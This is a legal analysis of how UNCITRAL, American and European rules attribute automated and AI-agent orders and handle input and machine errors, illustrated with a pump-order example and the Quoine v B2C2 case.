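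| A system sent it that the buyer, or someone on its behalf, had programmed to operate automatically | Yes | None |
| The seller properly applied a checking procedure to which the buyer had agreed | Yes, even if an outsider sent it | Until the buyer gives notice that the order is not its own and the seller has had reasonable time to react |
| The sender had access to the buyer's identification method through a relationship with the buyer or its agent | Yes | As above, and only if the seller neither knew nor should have known that the order was not the buyer's |

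Delegates added the rule on automatic systems at the last session. It contains no test of whether the system did what its owner wanted.

The last two rows protect a deceived seller. Suppose the firms have agreed that the buyer will sign its orders with a digital key, and a thief steals the key and orders 100 pumps. If the seller checks the signature properly, it may treat the order as the buyer's. Once the buyer gives notice of the theft, the seller has a reasonable time to stop, which in just-in-time supply includes time to adjust production. The notice does not undo what the seller has already done in reliance on the order. A buyer cannot use a notice to get out of an order that it really sent.

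UNCITRAL acknowledges that, under the agreed-procedure rule, a seller that applied the procedure properly could rely on the order even if it knew that the buyer had not sent it. At the last session, delegates rejected a proposal to require that the seller's reliance be "reasonable in the circumstances". They considered a rule on bad faith unnecessary and did not want vague standards to weaken the firms' agreements. A court might still protect the buyer, because article 3 requires it to consider good faith when interpreting the law, but the buyer would be arguing against the drafters' explanation.

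Delegates refused to extend this protection to sellers with no agreed procedure. They deleted a draft provision that could have made a buyer responsible for an impostor's message. UNCITRAL reports that they saw the provision as an unjustified change to the principle that impostors and unauthorised agents do not normally bind anyone else. The two firms can agree on a procedure with each other, or each can agree on it with the same service provider. But strangers with neither kind of agreement cannot use the rule, although UNCITRAL wrote the law partly for them.

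### Errors, duplicates and receipts

When a message counts as the buyer's, the seller may assume that the buyer meant to send the text it received. Article 13(5) makes an exception if the seller knew of an error in transmission, or would have known had it taken reasonable care or used an agreed procedure. Article 13(6) applies the same standard to duplicates. If an order for 100 pumps arrives twice, the seller may ship 200 unless it knew or should have known that the second message was a copy. A repeated control number would normally alert it to the duplication.

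Article 14 applies when the buyer asks for an acknowledgement or the firms have agreed on one. The buyer can declare that its order has no effect until the acknowledgement arrives. Otherwise, it must wait for the time the firms agreed on, or a reasonable time if they agreed on none, and then give the seller notice of a further deadline. If no acknowledgement arrives by that deadline, the buyer can notify the seller that it is treating the order as never sent, and look for pumps elsewhere.

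An acknowledgement creates a presumption that the order arrived, but not that the text received matches the text sent. If the acknowledgement also states that the order met technical requirements, the law presumes that too, which gives legal effect to an EDIFACT reply such as CONTRL. Contract law determines whether a reply also accepts the offer.

Some delegates thought the sender should choose the form of the acknowledgement, while others feared that senders would demand forms that automatic systems could not produce. They decided that only an agreement between the two sides can make a particular form compulsory. Without one, the seller can acknowledge the order by any message or conduct that shows it has arrived. Shipping the goods is enough, so the buyer could get no acknowledgement before the pumps arrive.

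Article 15 determines when a message is received. Suppose a seller offers 100 pumps and names an address for acceptances. An acceptance sent there is received when it enters the system at that address, even at midnight on a Friday. If the buyer sends it to another of the seller's addresses, it is received only when the seller retrieves it, perhaps on Monday. A program that reads every mailbox could cut the delay to seconds, if a court treats its reading as retrieval by the seller. If the seller has named no address, the message is received when it enters any of the seller's systems. A message can be received even if it is unintelligible or nobody reads it.

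Under UNCITRAL's Model Law, a message that cannot enter the seller's system because the system is down has not been received. UNCITRAL did not want to require every firm to keep its computers running at all times, so a buyer that waits until the last hour to accept takes the risk that the seller's system will be down. The Model Law leaves the question of when a contract is formed to national law, under which the answer may or may not depend on receipt.

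### Contracts between machines

The 1996 text did not state that two machines could form a contract. Article 12 of the Convention adds a rule for contracts between two automated message systems or between such a system and a person. A court may not deny these contracts validity on the "sole ground" that no person checked or took part in each automated step or the resulting contract.

*Legal aspects of electronic commerce* (2006), the UNCITRAL secretariat's explanatory note on the Convention, treats this rule as a clarification. Existing contract law did not seem to need changing, but several countries had found it useful to enact similar rules. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that Australia now has one in section 15C of its Electronic Transactions Act.

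The words "sole ground" in article 12 limit the rule's effect. A buyer cannot escape the contract merely by proving that no employee reviewed its computer's order for the pumps, but it can still rely on any other defence that national law provides. The rule also covers systems that are only partly automated. It still applies if the seller's manager approves every large order while the buyer's system buys without supervision, because one of the two systems can complete its task without human review.

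Article 11 of the Convention separately covers which side makes the offer. A website open to everyone only invites offers, even if it takes orders automatically, unless it clearly indicates that the seller intends to be bound. UNCITRAL chose this rule because a seller with limited stock could otherwise owe goods to an unlimited number of buyers. Some legal writers had argued that interactive sites make binding offers "while stocks last", since customers expect an order to conclude the deal. Under the rule, if a buyer's software orders 100 pumps from such a site, the order is normally the offer. The seller is not bound until it accepts, which its software may do a second later.

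### Why a program is not a sales agent

Lawyers often called automated systems "electronic agents", which suggests a comparison with human representatives. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that if a representative discloses whom they represent and has actual or apparent authority, the contract is between that principal and the other side. Apparent authority is the authority an outsider would reasonably believe the representative has. If the outsider does not know that a principal exists, the representative also becomes a party to the contract.

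UNCITRAL rejected the comparison between computers and human agents while preparing the Model Law, and again in its note on the Convention. It considered that principles of agency law, such as those that limit liability for an agent's faulty behaviour, could not apply to a computer. In its view, the person on whose behalf a computer was programmed should ultimately be responsible for any message it generates. UNCITRAL added in the note that a computer cannot have rights or obligations of its own.

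This is more a statement of policy than an argument, since the note does not explain why those limits could not apply. The pump order suggests a reason. Suppose a buyer tells a human representative to order no more than 300 pumps, and the representative orders 1,000. If the buyer successfully argues that the representative exceeded their authority, the seller may still have a claim against the representative. If the buyer could make the same argument about its software, the seller would have no one else to recover the loss from, since the program owns nothing.

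The American *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999) reached a similar result while keeping the word "agent". It defines an electronic agent as a program that can act or respond without review by an individual, but treats it as a tool, on the reasoning that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results because the tool has no will of its own. In its example, a carmaker's computer sends an order by EDI when certain conditions are met, and a supplier's computer confirms the order and processes the shipment.

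Section 14 of the Act is more direct than article 12 of the Convention. The West Virginia Legislature's version, *Automated transaction*, provides that electronic agents may form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. The Maine Legislature's version likewise leaves the terms of the contract to other law. The Act also leaves attribution to other law. It has no equivalent of the Model Law's rule on automatic systems, although its drafters stated in their introduction that the actions of such machines bind the user. The Act applies only where both sides have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances.

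Both sets of drafters assumed that a program could act only within its preset instructions, but in nearly identical words they described possible future systems that learn from experience and devise new instructions for themselves. The American drafters suggested that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent to account for these new abilities. UNCITRAL's note offers no separate rule for such systems. When UNCITRAL returned to automated contracting in 2022, it asked its working group first to compile and revise the existing provisions, and then to develop new ones.

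### The order for 1,000 pumps under article 13

In variant A, the buyer's system sends an order for 100 pumps and something changes the figure to 1,000 in transit. The order is still the buyer's, because its automatic system sent it. Whether the seller may rely on the higher figure depends on what it could have noticed:

| What the seller could have noticed | May it assume that the buyer wanted 1,000? |
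|---|---|
| The firms had agreed to check a digital signature covering the whole order, and the seller skipped the check | No |
| The item line reads 1,000, but the control total still reads 100 | Probably not, if a careful seller would have compared them |
| Nothing in the message reveals the change, and the buyer often orders 1,000 | Yes |
| Nothing in the message reveals the change, but the buyer has never ordered more than 100 | Uncertain |

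The last case is difficult because the exception covers only errors in transmission. A tenfold jump might make a careful seller suspect a mistake, but the cause could equally be a typing error or a fault in the buyer's software. A court would have to decide whether the seller should have asked the buyer to confirm the order. If the buyer has to pay for 1,000 pumps, the Model Law gives it no claim against the network company and has no rule like the European model contract's on liability for a network's mistakes.

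In variant C, the buyer's own software chose 1,000, and article 13 gives the buyer no defence. The seller received exactly what the buyer's system sent, so there was no transmission error to detect. The exception would not apply even if the seller had guessed that the software was faulty.

The wording of article 13(2)(b) leaves some room for a buyer using a ready-made AI agent to object that neither the buyer nor anyone acting on its behalf programmed the agent. The drafting history weighs against this objection. UNCITRAL reports that delegates had asked for a rule on programs "operated by or on behalf of the originator", and the note on the Convention also focuses on the entity for which the system is operated. On that reading, it makes no difference who wrote the software.

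None of this proves that the buyer owes $50,000. UNCITRAL states that article 13 is not meant to assign responsibility, and that other national law determines the legal consequences of a message. The buyer can still invoke that law if it releases a party from a mistake the other side knew about. But it has to do so as the author of the order and cannot blame its computer as though it were a separate party.

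### Does the user carry too much of the risk?

Under these rules, a firm is responsible for orders that it did not see or anticipate. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for recording what AI agents have consented to, criticizes section 14 of the American Act for binding people who are unaware of what their agents accept. A service may change its terms while the agent continues under the old ones, so the user's legal exposure grows unnoticed.

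The objection is stronger for a language-model agent than for a reordering program, whose rule the firm can read in advance. *Law at the Speed of AI* summarises the views of the legal scholar Kolt, who questions whether a foreseeability test suits agents that are highly unpredictable and hard to observe. He would divide liability among those who design, deploy and use an agent, according to their ability to prevent harm and their resources to remedy it. His proposal concerns liability for harm, not who is party to a contract, but the same reasoning could support a buyer's claim against the developer of its purchasing software.

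The usual reply is that third parties could not trust agents at all if principals could keep the gains from their agents' deals and refuse the losses, as *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues. If the price of pumps rises to $60 after the order, the buyer will be happy to keep 1,000 pumps at $50. If the price falls to $40, the buyer has a reason to claim that its software made a mistake, and the seller cannot look inside the software to check. The buyer also chose the system and could have capped its orders. A rule that bound the buyer only when it controlled its system would reward neglect. *Law at the Speed of AI* identifies this danger in the law on harm caused by AI agents, where an operator might avoid liability by failing to control its agent. Article 13 avoids the problem because it applies regardless of how closely the buyer supervised its system.

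This reply is convincing for orders that look normal. It is much weaker for a seller that notices an obvious mistake and ships the pumps anyway, because that seller did not rely on the order in good faith. Article 13 denies protection to a seller that should have noticed an error in transmission, but not to one that should have noticed an error in the buyer's software. Sellers' need to trust automated orders does not justify this difference. National rules on mistake may correct it, but they vary by country.

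Better evidence of authority could prevent some of these disputes. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes credentials that let a third party automatically confirm that an agent may act for its principal, and compares them to an agreed security procedure. If the buyer's credential also stated a limit of 300 pumps, the seller's system could reject an order for 1,000. The limit's legal effect under article 13 is less clear, because the article requires a human representative to have had authority but does not require this of an automatic system. Two firms could settle the point by contract, since the Model Law lets them vary article 13, but a seller dealing with the agent of an unknown buyer would have no such contract.

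## When can a person withdraw a mistake made to a machine?

Under article 14 of the 2005 Convention, a person who makes a typing error in another party's automated system can withdraw the faulty part of the message, but only if the system gave them no opportunity to correct it. They must also report the error as soon as possible after discovering it and must not have benefited from the goods. The rule fits variant B, in which the buyer's clerk means to order 100 pumps but types 1,000 into the seller's web form. The United States has a similar rule, while the European Union requires sellers to provide tools for correcting errors.

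### Why typing errors got their own rule

UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law left mistakes to national law, and the United Nations Sales Convention, a treaty on international sales of goods, excludes questions about a contract's validity. The drafters of the 2005 Convention also wanted to avoid different rules for electronic and paper contracts. According to UNCITRAL's *2005 Electronic Contracts Convention*, the published edition of the Convention's explanatory note, they made an exception for typing errors because people were more likely to make them when ordering from a machine and the machine was less likely to detect them.

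Suppose the clerk phones the seller and says "1,000" by mistake. A salesperson who knows the customer may ask whether that is right, and they can fix the order before anyone acts on it. If the clerk makes the same mistake on a website, the site may accept the order and start the shipment within seconds.

The drafters were also concerned about proof. In some countries, a party that wants to escape a mistake must show that the other side knew of it or should have known. A buyer who ordered from a salesperson could question that person, but UNCITRAL considered such proof almost impossible when an automated process had received the order. Proof is easier if the seller's software compares each order with the customer's earlier ones and records that 1,000 pumps is unusual. Where the seller's knowledge matters, this record helps the buyer, so a cautious seller might prefer not to keep one. Article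 14 removes that perverse incentive because it applies regardless of what the seller knew.

### Six conditions for one order

| Condition | Does variant B meet it? |
|---|---|
| A natural person made the error | Yes. The clerk made it, and the right to withdraw belongs to the buyer, for whom the clerk was acting |
| It was an input error | Yes, if a court believes that the clerk meant to type 100 |
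| The message went to another party's automated system | Yes, the seller's web shop |
| The system gave the person no opportunity to correct the error | This depends on how the seller designed the shop |
| The buyer reports the error as soon as possible after learning of it | This depends on how fast the buyer acts |
| The buyer has not used the goods or received any material benefit or value from them | Yes, until the factory starts using the pumps |

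An input error is usually a typing mistake, but UNCITRAL also mentions people who claimed that they had pressed "Enter" or clicked "I agree" by accident. If the clerk misreads a stock report and deliberately orders 1,000 pumps, that is a different kind of mistake, and national law governs it. Some errors are harder to classify. If the seller's form asks for the number of crates of ten and the clerk enters 100, meaning 100 single pumps, the clerk has typed the intended figure, but it is the wrong data for that field.

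The third condition excludes orders that a person handles at the other end. A web form that forwards orders to a salesperson, who answers each one by hand, is probably not an automated message system as the United Nations (2005) defined it. The article probably doesn't cover EDI either, because UNCITRAL limits the rule to errors in transmissions between a person and a machine. If the clerk types 1,000 into the buyer's own purchasing program and that program sends the order, two machines have exchanged the message.

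The time for giving notice starts when the buyer discovers the error. Some national laws let customers withdraw only while they are reviewing the order. UNCITRAL rejected that limit because a buyer may learn of the error only when the wrong quantity arrives. The buyer should then tell the seller that they made an error and do not intend to be bound by the faulty part of the order. How quickly they must do so depends on the circumstances, including how easily they can reach the seller. Until the notice arrives, the seller may rely on the order.

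A buyer can still withdraw after the pumps are delivered, but not after using any of them. This can be harsh on a buyer that needs its 100 pumps urgently. If it installs 100 and offers to return the other 900, it has benefited from the delivery and can no longer withdraw under article 14. The safe course is to leave all 1,000 in their boxes until the seller agrees to a partial return.

UNCITRAL gives another example of unfair withdrawal, in which the goods change in value before the buyer can return them. This is hard to reconcile with the treaty's wording if the price of pumps has fallen, because the buyer has gained nothing from holding them. The article also has no rule on who pays to return the pumps.

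A claim that meets all these conditions still fails if the Convention does not cover the contract. Besides consumer purchases, the text published by the Government of Benin excludes trades on regulated exchanges, foreign-exchange deals and interbank payment systems. A trader who types an extra zero into a stock exchange's system therefore cannot use article 14.

### With and without a confirmation screen

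UNCITRAL gives two examples of an opportunity to correct. The system may show a confirmation screen with everything the person entered, or send the order back and wait for the person to accept it again. The outcome of variant B depends largely on whether the seller has built one of these steps.

| What the seller's system does | What the buyer's side does | Can the buyer withdraw under article 14? |
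|---|---|---|
| Places the order at the first click | The clerk notices an hour later, and the buyer reports the error at once | Yes |
| Places the order at the first click | The buyer finds out when 1,000 pumps arrive, leaves them packed and reports the error at once | Yes |
| Places the order at the first click | The clerk notices the same day, but the buyer waits three weeks to see where prices go | Probably not |
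| Shows "1,000 pumps, total $50,000", with buttons to change or confirm | The clerk confirms without reading | No |
| Sends the details back and waits for a second acceptance | The clerk accepts | No |

Where the answer is no, the buyer can still rely on the national law of mistake or on its contract with the seller.

The drafters wanted sellers to respond to this difference. A seller without a correction step bears the risk of every customer's typing errors, and can shift that risk by adding one page to its web shop, which only the seller can do. But this gives sellers much less reason to make sure people read the page than to add it. Article 14 does not specify how prominent the quantity must be or whether an unusual order needs a special warning. A clerk who clicks through twenty such pages a day will usually miss an extra zero, and the seller will have the same protection as one that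 displayed the total in large red figures.

The timing of the opportunity is less clear. UNCITRAL describes it in one sentence as a chance to correct the error before sending the message, but in another includes safeguards for correcting an error afterwards. An automatic email thanking the buyer for ordering 1,000 pumps is probably not enough, because it arrives after the order and offers no way to change it. If the email contains a link that lets the buyer cancel within an hour, the seller can reasonably argue that it provided the opportunity.

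### Why the buyer cannot change 1,000 to 100

The buyer would want to keep the contract and correct the quantity. During the negotiations, some delegates proposed correction as the only remedy, partly to stop buyers from using a typing error to escape a bad bargain. Others wanted to let the mistaken party choose between correcting and withdrawing. UNCITRAL allowed only withdrawal.

It gave several reasons for allowing withdrawal but not correction. In most legal systems, a mistake lets a party get out of a transaction but doesn't entitle it to the one it wanted. A right to correct would also have imposed costs on the operators of automated systems, who can cancel a recorded order more easily than change it. And a seller that had made an offer would have had to keep it open for the corrected reply. The word "withdraw" was also a deliberate choice, because a phrase such as "avoid the consequences"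 could have led to disputes over whether the message was void from the beginning.

The buyer may withdraw only the portion of the message that contains the error, which is meant to save as much of the contract as possible. That works for a minor detail. If the clerk mistypes the name of the person who should receive the pumps, the buyer can withdraw the name and the sale stands. It does not work for the quantity:

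| Part of the order | Before withdrawal | After withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | Pump P-7 | Pump P-7 |
| Quantity | 1,000 | None |
| Price per pump | $50 | $50 |

Under the Sales Convention, an offer must fix the quantity or provide a way to determine it. The remaining order here is for an unknown number of pumps, so there is no contract unless another part of the message supplies the quantity. A separate field that capped the total at $5,000 might do so, because $5,000 would buy 100 pumps at $50 each.

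Without such a field, withdrawing the order for 1,000 pumps also leaves the buyer without the 100 it wanted. If the price has risen to $60, those 100 pumps will cost $6,000, $1,000 more than if the clerk had typed correctly. If the price has fallen to $40, the buyer can reorder for $4,000 and save $1,000 because of the error. The delegates who wanted correction as the only remedy had a point, since correction would have prevented both the loss and the windfall.

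### A remedy instead of a duty

UNCITRAL also considered requiring every operator of an automated system to provide correction tools. Some countries already had such a duty. Some fined operators that ignored it, while others let the customer rescind the contract or gave a consumer more time to cancel. The drafters thought the duty might encourage good business practice, but a commercial treaty could not supply a complete set of penalties for it, so they gave the mistaken party a remedy instead.

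One sentence in the explanatory note contradicts this account. UNCITRAL wrote in both the 2006 draft and the published English edition that article 14 "does oblige" the operator to make correction procedures available, and its French edition has the same meaning. The drafters almost certainly left out the word "not", because the treaty text contains no such obligation and UNCITRAL explains in the next paragraph of all three versions that it decided against one. A seller without a confirmation screen therefore takes a risk but does not breach the Convention.

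### The American and European rules

Section 10 of the American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act predates article 14 and closely resembles it. Illinois adopted the section in June 2021. Under *Effect of change or error* (Illinois General Assembly, 2021), an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent may avoid the effect of the message if the agent offered no way to prevent or correct the error. The individual must promptly give notice, take reasonable steps to return or destroy anything received, and have received no benefit from it.

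The European Union adopted the duty that UNCITRAL rejected. Its *Directive on electronic commerce* (2000) left member states to write the duty into their own law. The British version requires sellers to provide "appropriate, effective and accessible technical means" for finding and correcting input errors before the customer orders. It also requires them to acknowledge the order without undue delay. EU Monitor adds that sellers must explain clearly how consumers can find and correct typing errors.

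| Point | Article 14 | Section 10, errors by individuals | EU duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the seller provide a correction tool? | No, but it bears the risk if it doesn't | No, but it bears the risk if it doesn't | Yes |
| What can the mistaken party do? | Withdraw the faulty portion | Avoid the effect of the message | National law decides |
| Must it return the goods? | The article has no rule | It must take reasonable steps to do so | National law decides |
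| Does the rule protect consumers? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can the parties exclude it? | Yes | No | Only if neither is a consumer |

The last row matters most to businesses because article 3 of the Convention lets the parties exclude or change any of its provisions. A seller could include "all orders are final" in its website terms and argue that the buyer gave up its rights by accepting them. The American drafters saw no reason to permit this, since a seller that dislikes the rule can add a confirmation screen. Their reasoning applies equally to international trade, and UNCITRAL weakened the incentive it was trying to create by letting parties opt out.

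The European wording deals better with a badly designed screen. A seller that hides the quantity in small print may have provided an "opportunity" to correct it under article 14, but has arguably not provided "effective" means of correction. But the European duty helps the buyer only if national law attaches a useful consequence to its breach, and a fine paid to the state would still leave the buyer with 900 surplus pumps.

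Section 10 also contains a rule that article 14 lacks. If two parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party may avoid the effect of any error that the other would have caught by following it too. The rule covers human and machine errors, whether the sender or the recipient makes them. In variant A, where the quantity changes in transit, the buyer could therefore avoid the order for 1,000 if the seller skipped an agreed check of the control total that would have revealed the change.

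In variant B the clerk's typing produces a consistent order for 1,000 pumps, so comparing totals would not reveal the error. A procedure requiring the seller to phone a named manager about any order above 300 would reveal it. If the buyer follows its part of the procedure and the seller forgets to call, the buyer has a good argument under this rule, even if the seller also had a confirmation screen.

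An act of 2009, reproduced in ICT Policy Africa's *Electronic Communications and Transactions* (2009), follows none of these models. It provides that no agreement forms if a person makes a material error with an electronic agent and meets conditions like the American ones. The parties then need not argue about which part of the order survives, but they lose the whole agreement even if the error affected only part of it.

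### False claims and instant delivery

If the price fell from $50 to $40 a pump, a buyer that had deliberately ordered 1,000 could claim that the clerk mistyped, withdraw the order, and save $10,000 by reordering. UNCITRAL expected courts to weigh all the evidence in such cases, including the buyer's credibility. An internal request for 100 pumps, dated before the order, would support the claim. A history of orders for 800 or more, or a complaint sent an hour after the price fell, would undermine it.

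UNCITRAL adds, confusingly, that article 14 does not require a court to determine the sender's intent. A court can hardly decide that 1,000 was a typing error without deciding what the clerk meant to type. The remark makes more sense as a reply to delegates who wanted to restrict the right to withdraw further. UNCITRAL refused because the seller could have prevented the dispute with a correction step, and a narrower right would have given sellers less reason to add one. This reasoning is persuasive about the seller's choice, but it means that a seller with a badly built website will sometimes lose to a dishonest buyer.

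Court decisions that apply article 14 or its American counterpart seem to be very rare, so terms such as "material benefit" have no settled meaning. The Convention is in force in few states and excludes consumers, who probably make most of the typing errors on websites. Many web shops show a review page before payment, so the rule does not cover their customers' errors. The shortage of cases could mean that the incentive works or that few people know the rule exists.

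Instant delivery leaves a larger gap in the right to withdraw. Suppose the clerk means to buy one market report but orders a set of ten, which the seller's system delivers immediately. The clerk can delete the files, but UNCITRAL considers access to information alone a benefit that a buyer cannot return. The buyer may therefore lose the right to withdraw before noticing the error. Article 14 poses little risk to sellers of information, so they have little reason to add a confirmation screen, even though their customers have the least time to react.

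The outcome may differ for digital goods that are useless until someone activates them. A buyer that receives 1,000 software licences instead of 100 and leaves them unused can argue that it has gained nothing, especially if the seller can disable the keys. A Maryland consumer rule, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Electronic error*, requires the consumer to return copies promptly, or to pass them on or destroy them as the seller reasonably instructs. This is practical for software, but the seller of a confidential report still has to trust that the customer has not read it.

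### When an AI agent fills in the form

Article 14 protects only natural persons, so it is doubtful whether it applies when the buyer uses an AI agent to place the order. The answer depends largely on where the error arises.

If the clerk mistakenly types "order 1,000 pumps" to the buyer's own agent and the agent enters 1,000 in the seller's form, a person has made the error, but the seller's system received input only from the agent. On UNCITRAL's reading, the rule does not cover this error, just as it probably doesn't cover a clerk's typing mistake in an EDI program. If the clerk correctly types 100 and the agent enters 1,000, no natural person has made an input error, and the buyer needs a rule on mistakes by machines.

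A mixed case is harder, such as when the agent enters 1,000 in the form and the clerk glances at it and clicks "order". The clerk sent the message personally, and UNCITRAL counts an unintended click as a possible input error. But this clerk meant to click and overlooked a figure the agent had entered. A court could reasonably decide either way.

When an agent is buying, the seller's confirmation screen may appear for a fraction of a second before the agent confirms, and no person sees it. The seller has still done what the drafters wanted, and usually cannot tell that it was dealing with software, so it would be unfair to deny it protection because no person saw the screen. The useful safeguard therefore has to be on the buyer's side, where the agent can show its user the quantity and the total before it confirms. The 2009 act allocates this risk differently, binding a party that deals with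 an electronic agent only to terms that a person representing that party was able to review beforehand. A seller could answer that the buyer was able to review the screen and chose to send an agent.

Article 14 applies more easily when the seller is the one using an AI agent. A clerk who mistakenly types 1,000 into the seller's chat window makes an input error in another party's automated system. If the agent replies, "That is ten times your usual order. Shall I go ahead with 1,000 pumps for $50,000?", it gives the clerk a better opportunity to correct the error than most confirmation screens do. It also detects the error, which the drafters assumed a machine could not do.

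UNCITRAL has not proposed adapting the rule to these cases. Its May 2026 note on merging its electronic-commerce texts (UNCITRAL, 2026) still lets a natural person withdraw an error only if they made it themselves and the system gave them no opportunity to correct it. The main addition is that the rule would expressly cover errors made while performing a contract as well as while forming one. A clerk who ordered 100 pumps correctly but then typed the wrong delivery address into the seller's system could rely on the rule, but not if the clerk's AI agent had entered the address.

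## What happens when the machine itself makes the mistake?

A firm normally bears the loss when its own automated system sends a mistaken order, unless the other side knew or should have known of the mistake. That exception is hard to apply when the other side is also a computer. In a 2020 Singapore appeal, most of the judges looked at what the programmer had known. UNCITRAL's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting includes a more generous rule, based on what both parties could reasonably have expected or known, but states may leave it out. Under either approach, the buyer in variant C, whose software orders 1,000 pumps instead of 100, will usually have to pay a seller that had no way of recognising the error.

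### The question UNCITRAL left open in 2005

The 2005 Convention lets people withdraw some typing errors but has no similar rule for errors by the system. UNCITRAL's *Explanatory note on the Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications* (2006) explains why. The general rule is that a firm answers for its system's messages, but during the work on the 1996 Model Law, some participants had already argued for an exception for erroneous messages that the firm could not reasonably have anticipated. How responsible the firm should be might also depend on how much control it had over the software.

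UNCITRAL thought these questions were too complex for a uniform rule at that stage, since the answers could vary with national law and the facts. It left the courts to develop the law.

### How a password change led to trades at 250 times the market rate

The Singapore Court of Appeal decided such a case in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran an online cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, a trader that keeps a market active by constantly offering to buy and sell. Quoine's chief technical officer estimated that the company made about 98% of the market-making trades on the exchange. A Quoine program collected prices from other exchanges and used them to set its offers.

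B2C2, an English company, traded on the exchange through its own software, which normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. The software's designer, B2C2 director Maxime Boonen, knew that it would stop working if there were too few orders, so he gave it a fallback price. For sales of Ethereum (ETH), he eventually set this at 10 Bitcoin (BTC) for 1 ETH. The market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04 BTC.

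| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 April | Quoine changes some passwords but overlooks a related change to its pricing program, which loses access to outside prices and stops placing new orders |
| 13 to 19 April | The existing orders gradually run out |
| 19 April | Using the few prices left, the exchange calculates that two customers may be unable to repay ETH they have borrowed. It automatically buys ETH for them at the best price available, which is now B2C2's fallback price |
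| 20 April | Boonen emails Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", and Quoine cancels the trades |

The two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, paid 9.99999 or 10 BTC for each ETH. B2C2 sold 309.2518 ETH for 3,092.517116 BTC. At the market rate, it would have cost about 12.4 BTC. The exchange did not check whether customers could afford such purchases, and it charged about 3,000 BTC to Pulsar, which had about 13.5 BTC. The majority counted 13 trades and the dissenting judge referred to seven B2C2 orders, which can both be right because an exchange can fill one order through several trades.

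B2C2 sued Quoine for cancelling the trades. Quoine's terms stated that a filled order was irreversible. Quoine had posted a warning on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the judges held that this warning was not part of the contract. Quoine's main remaining defence was that the customers had bought by mistake.

### What did the programmer know?

Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party actually knew it. A court may also set the contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably.

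In February 2020, four of the five judges rejected both defences. They first held that the customers had made no mistake about a term. The exchange had placed orders to buy at the best available price, and the programs on both sides had worked as their designers intended. The customers were wrong only about the circumstances, because they assumed the exchange would not fail. The majority compared this with an English case in which a company got a date wrong when it settled a shipping claim. The other side noticed and kept quiet, but the settlement stood because the date was not one of its terms.

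The majority then considered what B2C2 had known, in case there had been a relevant mistake. Nobody at either firm knew about the trades while they were happening. But B2C2's software was deterministic: the same input always produced the same output, so it could do only what its programmer, Boonen, had written. The judges therefore asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the fallback price, and whether he had acted to exploit such a mistake.

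They found that he had not. The trial judge had accepted that Boonen set the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen had thought a trade at that price unlikely and had not considered the exchange's forced purchases for borrowers. His email the next morning did not count because it showed what he thought after the trades.

B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract, but the damages were still undecided. The Singapore Court of Appeal overturned a separate finding that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for B2C2. The trial judge had already refused to order Quoine to return the bitcoin, because its price had risen so much that returning it would have caused Quoine substantial hardship.

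Academics had criticized the trial judge's reliance on the programmer's knowledge before the appeal was decided. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik argued that a firm that learns of its contracts only after they are made cannot know of the other side's mistake at the time of contracting, so the usual rule would make every automated trader immune. They also thought it unrealistic to treat a programmer as knowing about a future mistake. Nik Yeo and Joseph Farmer pointed out the same mismatch in timing.

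The majority replied that a programmer need only anticipate the type of mistake, not its details. The trial judge had looked at the time of programming, but the majority also counted anything the programmer, or the person running the program, learned before the contract was formed. If Boonen had discovered on 18 April that Quoine's prices were failing and had left his software running to profit from it, B2C2 could have lost.

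This reply deals well with a trader who plans to exploit mistakes, but it is less convincing for one who gives little thought to why anybody would pay 250 times the market rate. Such a trader may be careless enough that it should have known of the mistake, but the buyer must still prove unconscionable conduct, and thoughtlessness rarely amounts to that.

### The case for asking a reasonable trader

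Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, agreed that the customers had made no mistake about a term, but he would have let Quoine cancel the trades under the court's more flexible power to set contracts aside. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. He thought such a trader would obviously have blamed a major breakdown, because Boonen had done so as soon as he looked into the trades. Mance argued that the majority's approach would let Quoine win only if it showed that Boonen had foreseen these particular trades or had known that every trade at his fallback price must be a mistake.

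The majority considered this kind of test artificial. The parties had chosen to trade without human review and had not bargained for a chance to check each contract, so a court should not give them one afterwards. Mance answered that contract law regularly depends on what reasonable people would have understood. In his view, parties who used computers did not thereby accept every result of an obvious breakdown: "Computers are outworkers, not overlords". He added that such a breakdown might be nobody's fault, for example if a mouse ate through a cable.

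Cancelling trades can harm people who had no part in them. B2C2's software had resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Nobody argued that these sales prevented the reversal, but Mance would have allowed a court to refuse relief if an innocent buyer had since acquired the asset.

Mance's test gives a fairer result in this case, and it is easy to apply because the price was 250 times too high. At 1.5 times the market rate, it would be much harder to apply, because a reasonable trader could not tell a fault from a customer in a hurry. The majority's rule makes traders more certain that a completed trade will stand, but it lets some of them keep windfalls they don't deserve.

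Neither opinion settles how the law should treat an agent built on a language model. The majority relied on the fact that a deterministic program does only what its programmer wrote. A language model can respond differently to the same order, and one company may have trained it while another wrote its instructions. The trial judge expected the law to develop for artificial intelligence that might be said to have "a mind of its own". Until then, courts can at least examine the person running the program, whom the majority also mentioned.

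### Articles 5 to 10 of the 2024 Model Law

UNCITRAL addressed the subject again in its Model Law on Automated Contracting. Unlike the 2005 Convention, the Model Law does not exclude consumer purchases or financial trades, but laws that regulate those transactions take precedence over it. UNCITRAL (2025) explains the articles in a guide for states that want to enact them.

| Article | Rule | Example |
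|---|---|---|
| 5 | A contract or action is not invalid solely because no person reviewed it | Two programs agree on a sale of 100 pumps |
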